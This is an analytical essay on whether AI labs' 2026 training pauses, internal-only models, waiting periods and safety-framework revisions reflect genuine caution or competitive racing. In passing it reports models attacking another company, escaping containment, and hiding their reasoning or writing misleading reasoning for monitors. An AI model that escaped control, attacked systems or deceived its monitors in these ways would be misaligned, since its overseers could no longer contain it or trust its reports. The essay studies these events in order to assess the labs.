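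Anthropic's competitive position meant it had even less to lose by delaying. OpenAI had just lost up to 25 days to its own two pauses, not counting the hold on its largest run. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks OpenAI had to slow down by about as much as Anthropic did, and suspects that Chinese developers are falling further behind because American labs have made it harder to train a model by copying theirs. If so, Anthropic could delay its run with less fear of being overtaken. A six-week delay while a rival was training at full speed would have been stronger evidence of caution.

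OpenAI has said less about its own losses. In August, it wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without saying how long the delays were. It has also said that pausing put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its launch schedule shows no obvious setback, since GPT-6 Astra came out only two weeks after the August announcement, but that model was already well advanced. If the pauses set OpenAI back, the effect should be visible in models released in 2027.

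A lab that pauses may recover some of the cost through goodwill. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that the shift of focus towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it, because it would maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. That confidence is valuable to a company with large customers, worried regulators and shares to sell, so an outsider estimating the cost of a pause should subtract the value of that confidence.

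### Publicity and chip shortages

Anthropic may not have delayed anything. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the supposed pause was an ordinary part of the schedule.

The commenter Jacob Young expects that somebody would blow the whistle if Anthropic used the delay as cover to race ahead. This is plausible, because many employees must know when the run was due to start, and several people who left Anthropic in 2026 have publicly criticized it. But a whistleblower is much more likely to expose an invented delay than an exaggerated motive. Amodei wrote that the company delayed the run "primarily" for security and alignment, which allows for other reasons. If the run was also waiting for chips or data, few employees would think that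 was worth telling the press.

A commenter called Afterimage makes a different argument, that Amodei wouldn't throw away Anthropic's reputation for such a small gain unless superintelligence were only a few months away. That is probably true, but Patell and Guest's argument about aggressive countries implies that outsiders should trust a lab's pauses least in those final months, when a pause would matter most.

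RogerDearnaley's defense is that the delay came with other expensive steps, including moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. Those moves would make the delay more believable if outsiders could confirm them, because a lab that was only relabeling its existing schedule as a delay would have no need to reassign anyone. The moves would also leave fewer people to speed up capability work once the delay ended.

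Publicity is an obvious motive for announcing a pause. Amodei revealed the delay in an essay promoting new AI laws, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Nolan notes that the summer's pauses came as both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and that they seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety. In Amodei's terms, this could be the Race to the Top, with each lab making restraint more respectable for the other. But a racing lab would also want the good publicity that a pause brings.

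However, a lab can want publicity and still lose time. If training really stops for two weeks, rivals gain two weeks whatever the reason. The publicity matters because it partly makes up for the lost time, so a racing lab is more likely to accept a pause. It matters most when the pause is short, sets the lab back little, and gets worldwide coverage, which fairly describes most of the pauses in 2026.

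A lab that is short of chips may also have to stop some training anyway, and could call the pause a safety measure. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing customers using Astra. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports the freeze alongside Altman's remarks to staff about a possible industry-wide slowdown.

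The timing fits this explanation poorly. OpenAI began its first pause in the summer, weeks before Astra went on sale and created the shortage. It also added monitoring that uses more chips, which would be an odd response to a shortage. And if OpenAI had stopped training to free chips for customers, it should have had less need to turn new ones away. This evidence isn't conclusive, because chips in a research cluster may be hard to switch to serving customers, and a shortage could still have made the September pause easier to accept.

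Compute records like those Dean and Larsen propose would help show whether a pause was genuine or caused by a shortage of chips. If the share of a lab's chips serving customers jumped during the pause, a shortage would seem more likely. If the chips sat idle or went to safety research, the pause would look more genuine.

### Pausing before something goes wrong

Most of the training pauses of 2026 followed an incident. Even a racing lab might well pause after its models had attacked another company, because a second attack could bring lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers, which would hurt the lab more than two weeks without some training.

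A pause is stronger evidence of caution when nothing has gone wrong, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 90% of cautious labs and 60% of racing labs would pause after a serious breach. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an observer who started at even odds would think a lab that paused was 60% likely to be cautious. If nothing had gone wrong, perhaps 30% of cautious labs and 10% of racing labs would pause. The ratio would then be 3, and the observer would think the lab 75% likely to be cautious.

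Continuing after a breach would be stronger evidence than either pause. In the same example, 10% of cautious labs and 40% of racing labs would continue, a ratio of 0.25, so a lab that did would be only 20% likely to be cautious. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic continued after a breach in the summer, but that is only weak evidence that they are cautious.

Some people in the industry want labs to stop sooner. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the summer's pauses and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable instead of ad hoc. He also thought the labs still lacked serious preventive controls, and OpenAI's second escape came less than three weeks later.

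The line between proactive and reactive decisions isn't always clear. OpenAI's August slowdown was partly proactive, because the company stopped many Astra jobs on preliminary evidence that the model could be dangerous. Constantin notes that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. In both cases, though, the company had recently had a serious incident with other models and was under intense scrutiny, so its test results weren't its only reason to be careful.

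Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest proactive case of the year. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it, and that Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay did follow a summer in which Anthropic's models had misbehaved on real systems. By November, though, Anthropic could probably have started the run without much public criticism, since few outsiders would have known that it was about to begin.

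That also makes the delay harder to verify. After a breach, the date of the incident is public, and journalists can ask what the lab stopped and when. A proactive delay has no such starting point, and its length depends on when the lab would otherwise have begun. Anthropic could make its next delay much more convincing by telling outside evaluators in advance when it plans to start each large run and which chips it has reserved for it.

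## Does holding a model back slow the lab's own development?

When a lab withholds a finished model from customers, its own staff can usually keep using it. If the model is good at writing code and running experiments, it can help them build its successor. The lab then loses some sales, but its development slows little, and it may even gain on competitors that have nothing as good.

OpenAI seems to have benefited from having GPT-6 Astra to itself before launch. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote two days after the launch. Sottiaux called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. These appear to be product plans, and Sottiaux had a new model to promote, so the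 post doesn't show that model research sped up as much. But it makes the delay before launch look less harmful to OpenAI, even though the company gave up sales and paused many Astra jobs that August.

Keeping a model inside the lab doesn't remove the danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing before release to crash tests for cars, which make sense because a car mainly endangers the people who buy it. But a capable AI model can attack other companies before it is released, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

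### How far ahead are the internal models?

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a lab uses internally and the best one it offers the public. In November 2026, METR published a chart that places public Claude models and unreleased snapshots on Anthropic's capability index. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used this chart to estimate that Anthropic's gap averaged about 5 points.

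Brinton averaged the daily gap from late February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September. Accounting for the weeks in June when the public lost access to Fable 5 raises the average to 5.4 points. Anthropic restricted Fable 5 at the government's request, so this part of the gap isn't evidence about the company's own choices.

Labs that behave very differently can have nearly the same average gap between their internal and public models. Suppose staff get a model that is 8 points better than the public one, the lab releases it after 60 days, and the next internal model arrives 40 days later. The gap is 8 points for 60 days and zero for the next 40, so it averages 4.8 points. A lab whose internal model is always about 5 points better than its public one would have nearly the same average. The first lab may just be testing its models before release,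 while the second has a permanent private lead.

The estimate could also be too low, because METR dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, and a smaller group of researchers may have had it earlier. It could be too high, because the period starts with Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. The average over several years is probably smaller.

Converting the 5 points into months requires assuming how fast Anthropic's models normally improve. The gap is 4.4 months at the rate Anthropic measured up to Opus 4.6, 13.6 points a year, and 2.1 months at the newer rate of about 29 points a year. Neither rate is clearly right, because Anthropic's pace was changing during the months that Brinton averaged. A point also may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

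Launch dates provide a rough check that doesn't depend on the index. Fable 5, the first Mythos-tier model available to the public, came out on June 9, about three and a half months after staff got the early version. That gap is between the two estimates, although Fable 5 was a later model and may have been better than the February version.

A cautious lab can also have a large gap. If it adds two months of testing before release and lets its staff use the model in the meantime, its gap grows. The gap is better evidence of racing if the lab uses the model during those two months to improve the next one.

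The gap also makes a lab's speed harder to judge from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. Including them raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times, so the estimate from public models alone was roughly correct, but it was easier to explain as a single jump.

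### What staff gain from an unreleased model

In March 2026, before any outside organization had Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit of having an unreleased model, because without Mythos Preview the staff would still have had Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy.

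Tests that compare one Claude model with another are more useful here. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. This suggests that staff with the newer model were getting better advice, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had done badly.

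Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI now does. According to IT之家, the company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

The ratings follow a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement, through AI assisting, collaborating and leading, to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the "collaborating" level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

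The obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude. If it was too generous throughout, the 26% is too high but the rise since February is still real. A task counts as led by AI only once it passes a threshold, so a moderate improvement can push many tasks over at the same time, and the rise doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful in six months. The tasks that people still lead may also be the ones that matter most, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

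### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To get a more independent view, Anthropic let METR examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

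METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by METR's figures, the company's benchmark gains over the latest year roughly matched those of the previous two years combined.

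METR's main estimate of the speedup, based on Anthropic's index, is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The well-specified tasks are also ones that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

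METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it soon might.

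In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration of the company's R&D. An outsider relying on that version would have thought the company was moving more slowly than it was. METR still agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low.

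Doubling the overall rate of progress requires speeding up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In her calculation, capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to contribute three units instead of one to double the total from two to four.

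Better software in turn takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling software progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for a software speedup of two to three times, which means four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her rough estimate for today is about ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from using internal models. It is encouraging that the two estimates are close, but both are rough, and employees' earlier estimates were probably too high.

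Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic also expanded the compute its researchers use for experiments, which it had good reason to do, AI's share falls below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such an expansion, because a lab can run many more experiments without growing its main training runs any faster.

The disagreement affects how much a lab gains by keeping its best model to itself. If most of the acceleration comes from AI, a lab that holds back a model but uses it for research loses very little ground in the race. If extra chips explain more than half of the acceleration, private access to the model matters less. The 80% figure covers help from all AI models, including those the public can use, so unreleased models must account for a smaller share.

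### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion as Anthropic's. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which, with some steering, can do a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Liberty reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

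Those numbers show that OpenAI relies heavily on its own models, but not how much faster its models are improving as a result. An agent can work all day on an experiment that teaches researchers nothing, and a researcher with free access to AI will use it for things that aren't worth $600.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI has sped up its progress. If its October statement that the effect was not significant is right, it would gain less than its rivals from using a withheld model internally, so delaying a release would be a bigger sacrifice for it. But the three companies have published different kinds of evidence, and only Anthropic's has had a detailed outside assessment, so nobody can yet rank the labs by how much their private models help them.

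### Models that employees don't want to release

The gap could become much larger if labs stop releasing their best models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

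According to Mills, people at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders might then benefit from them only through products in areas such as science and mathematics. Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Some sources fear that executives will put profits first.

The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist. Mills doesn't say what share of employees hold these views. But the companies' replies don't contradict the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when doing so hurts it.

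Keeping a model internal would be poor evidence of caution, because the lab could still use it to help build the next one. The lab would lose revenue from its best model, but competitors couldn't train on the model's answers, and the lab wouldn't need any chips to serve it to customers. Stopping the training of new models would be much better evidence, because the lab would give up progress.

A model kept inside the lab may also have fewer restrictions than one on sale. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written a paper with leading scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Both labs have strengthened their internal monitoring since the summer's incidents, so the warning may describe their earlier practice better than their current one.

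### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a set time after training during which a lab may not use a new model to make later models more capable. The lab can still test the model, and its researchers can keep using the previous one. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, with a government agency able to extend it. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

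Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how far each version would push back two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimate for 14 days assumes that Anthropic keeps to the rule throughout the period of fastest progress.

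The second milestone is delayed more than the first, probably because the same wait leaves researchers further behind as research speeds up. A researcher using a two-month-old model is 4 points behind if models improve by 2 points a month, and 20 points behind if they improve by 10.

Even the 14-day waiting period would slow a lab's development more than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, because it takes the lab's best tool away from all its capability researchers at once. A racing lab should therefore be more reluctant to accept a waiting period than a much longer release delay.

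Anthropic's trial is only moderate evidence of caution for now. Amodei describes it as an experiment, so Anthropic could drop it once waiting puts the company at a disadvantage. The wait is also less than a quarter as long as the shortest one he wants for the whole industry. He could sincerely want a longer wait for everyone, since a lab that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but a racing lab could also prefer a common rule.

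A lab could also follow the rule without losing much. It could release a series of small improvements, none of which counts as a significantly more capable model, or use early snapshots during training and start the period only when the final version is ready. It could also let researchers use the new model for projects labelled as safety work that also help develop the next model. Most of these loopholes would close if the period started when anyone at the lab first used a snapshot for research, and if small improvements were added together when applying the threshold.

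### Using only public models for research

Brinton wants a stricter rule, under which labs could use only publicly released models for their own research. He argues that the gap between internal and public models makes AI development less transparent and intensifies the race unnecessarily. He thinks his rule would close the gap without much harm to the labs' revenue or America's lead over China, though he doesn't expect it to slow development enough by itself. Patel similarly proposes that a model be public for at least 90 days before a lab can use it to help build its successor.

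Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic's researchers would have worked with models about 5 points weaker on average between February and September. On the faster trend, 5 points is about two months of progress, so the rule might slow the company by roughly as much as the shortest waiting period Amodei proposes. Patel's version would slow it more, since the 90 days would begin only at release.

Both proposals would also make a lab's private lead much harder to hide, which should make restraint easier to sustain if Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden progress. If every model used for research were public, competitors would know roughly how far ahead the lab was. Outside researchers could also study a model's faults before it shaped the next one.

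The main problem is the incentive to release too soon. Limiting Mythos Preview to selected organizations for nine weeks gave defenders a head start. Unless a limited release counted as a public one, Brinton's rule would have made Anthropic choose between releasing the model at once and doing research without it during that time. A cautious lab might accept doing without the model, but a racing lab would be tempted to release it at once. Under Patel's rule, too, every day a lab cut from its testing would let it use the model for research sooner. An ordinary waiting period doesn't create this incentive, because it lasts just as long whether or not the model is public.

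Brinton's title suggests that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for AI research. That argument is strong when the danger comes from the model itself. If a model hides its reasoning and breaks out of test environments, letting it help design its successor may be worse than selling it. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from users. A model that would help a stranger make a biological weapon poses much less risk when only a few hundred monitored researchers can use it, and a rule that treats the two cases alike could lead a lab to release that model to the public.

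The rule would be safer if someone other than the lab decided when a model was fit for release. Amodei has proposed that the government be able to block both commercial releases and internal use, and the AI Futures Project agrees. A lab that rushed its testing would then risk a refusal, and it could not use a model that failed to help build the next one. Without such a check, an ordinary waiting period of 60 to 90 days is the better choice, because it slows the lab's research without giving it a reason to release a dangerous model.

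## Does the lab keep its safety rules when they cost it something?

A waiting period slows a lab only if the lab keeps to it when waiting puts the lab at a disadvantage, and the same is true of every other rule a lab sets for itself. Most of these rules are in the labs' safety frameworks, which the labs have revised repeatedly since the first ones appeared in 2023. A lab can always obey its framework without ever giving anything up for it, if it changes each rule before following that rule would require a sacrifice.

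### How a framework works

A framework consists mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the lab thinks the model needs extra protection, the lab promises to add that protection. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous requests, looser filters only for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

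A safety framework can slow a lab only when a model is ready before its safeguards are. The lab can then wait, go ahead anyway, or change the rule. Changing the rule is less embarrassing than breaking it, because the lab can still truthfully say it complies with its framework.

Anthropic used to promise "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

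OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds for each type of risk. A model that reaches "high" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. That is why OpenAI's concern about Astra's cyber abilities held up research jobs as well as the launch. This is the best example of a lab keeping a safety rule that delayed its own work, although OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure at the time.

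Anthropic's main example is from May 2025, when it first activated its third level of safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that might help make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which is what a cautious lab should do. But it says ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost, so we can't predict much from the episode about whether Anthropic would keep a rule if that meant losing its competitive position.

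### If a rival goes ahead without equal safeguards

All three leading labs have stated in writing that their safety rules may depend on what competitors do, but in quite different ways.

OpenAI added its clause on April 15, 2025, in version 2 of its framework. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, limiting how much its own safeguards could help. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI has to confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

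OpenAI released new models o3 and o4-mini the next day but judged that neither reached the high threshold, so it had no immediate use for the clause. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set out to rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may not last.

Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It did not promise to announce a change or to stay ahead of the least careful developer.

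Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

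| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
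| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where a racing lab and a cautious one should differ most. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

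If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and goes ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

OpenAI's clause protects better against labs repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other. If two labs both promised to stay safer than any rival they cited to justify weaker safeguards, neither could keep citing the other to lower its own standards. But every lab could still lower its standards to just above those of the least careful developer in the world, so the promise guarantees little if that developer has almost no safeguards.

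### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic gave three reasons. It often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments, especially in Washington, had done less about safety than it had hoped. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more advanced models. The research organization RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

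Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. The company says it rejected this option because that would have undermined the intent of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than making it meaningless through loose definitions, and outsiders can at least see what changed.

But the new policy also describes what Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risk low, and then says the company may not do all of it if others don't. Accepting less safety than you think is right because of your rivals is close to the definition of racing. Anthropic would answer that stopping while others continue could make the world less safe, so going ahead would be the cautious choice. Either a cautious lab that believed this or a racing lab that didn't could have written the same policy.

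The promise was never as firm as many people thought, because earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Even so, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any lab worthless. Such promises do have some value, since the old rule got Anthropic to build the ASL-3 safeguards. But a public promise constrains a lab only if breaking it harms the lab, and Anthropic was still able to sell shares to the public nine months later.

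### How to read a revision

A revision is most suspicious when it loosens a rule that an upcoming model would have triggered and the lab doesn't explain the change. The table applies both criteria to every version of Anthropic's policy since the start of 2025, based on the changelog in version 3.4.

| Version | Main changes | Stricter or looser? | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, Mar 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Both | ASL-3 activated in May |
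| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Looser | ASL-3 activated eight days later |
| 3.0, Feb 24, 2026 | Removed the pause commitment; added regular risk reports and some outside review | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Staff got an early Mythos Preview at about the same time |
| 3.1, Apr 2 | Defined the AI research threshold as doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Looser than one reading of 3.0 | Mythos Preview five days later |
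| 3.2, Apr 29 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | Opus 4.8 a month later |
| 3.3, May 26 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | Opus 4.8 two days later, Mythos 5 two weeks later |
| 3.4, July 8 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; let fewer staff see full risk reports; required disclosure of redactions | Mostly looser | Opus 5 16 days later |

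The last column is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it looks, because the company releases models so often. Between mid-February and early October 2026, about half of all days fell within the two weeks before a launch. Only two of the five versions from that period came out in those windows, which is no more than you would expect by chance. A revision's date is informative only if the next model would have triggered the rule that changed.

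In May 2025, Anthropic lowered a security requirement eight days before it first applied. Anthropic explained that, in its view, the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, when it had no model waiting to be released.

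Version 3.0 of the policy is harder to judge. Two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. The existing requirements for crossing that threshold therefore seemed about to apply. Anthropic did not need to rewrite the policy to avoid a pause that spring, though, because those requirements were only ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It was already publishing similar reports voluntarily.

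The old policy's next threshold was a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Such a model would have needed far stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had never fully defined. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the new policy's version of that threshold. If the old rule had stayed in place, Anthropic would therefore probably have had to either pause or openly break it within nine months. Anthropic was open about acting early, writing in February that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

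The April change also had a larger effect than Anthropic's description of it as a clarification suggests. The threshold in version 3.0 could be read as requiring AI to double the overall rate of progress or as requiring it to double researchers' productivity, and the April wording adopted the first reading. Cotra's calculation implies that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, so the April wording set a much higher bar. In Anthropic's March poll, research staff had reported such large gains from Mythos Preview that the model would probably have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading, even if they were exaggerating considerably.

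Anthropic chose the more sensible meaning, which concerns faster progress rather than more productive researchers. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, and researchers can become more productive without causing it. But a lab that cared mainly about not triggering its safety rules would have made the same choice.

### METR's review of the August risk report

The most useful outside check so far also concerns the AI research threshold. Under version 3.4, a lab-wide speedup counts if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic treats this as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

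The July revision added an exception for cases where AI tools double the pace of progress but other factors, such as ideas becoming harder to find, cancel out the gain. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in such a case. It reasoned that a steady pace might well remain steady, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. The exception took effect a week before July 15, the date of the models that the August report covered.

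The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the speedup from AI at well above zero but less than double. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

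METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so the low risk doesn't excuse missing the warning.

The dispute was partly about the burden of proof. Nobody can measure a speedup accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to handle such uncertainty by showing that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. It could hardly have shown that in August while writing privately that it might have crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been met, so the same uncertainty worked in the company's favor.

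The timing of the revision was suspicious, but the July exception didn't help Anthropic avoid the threshold, because METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had sped up.

Anthropic also had little to gain from avoiding the threshold. Crossing it doesn't require a pause unless one of the situations in the appendix applies. It does require an outside review if Anthropic removes important information from the public report, but Anthropic had already voluntarily given METR the private version. Anthropic had also taken METR's criticism before. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report.

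Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. In the first week of November, it told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its review on November 5, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic published a system card stating that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. The next day, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction.

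Declaring the threshold met is some evidence of good faith, since Anthropic could have kept disputing the exact figures. But a company that misleads investors about a known risk can face lawsuits, so a racing lab about to sell shares might have made the same admission. The declaration also wasn't a sacrifice, because meeting the threshold still didn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its pretraining delay later that month went further than the threshold required, so it is better evidence of caution.

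### Should labs be free to change their rules?

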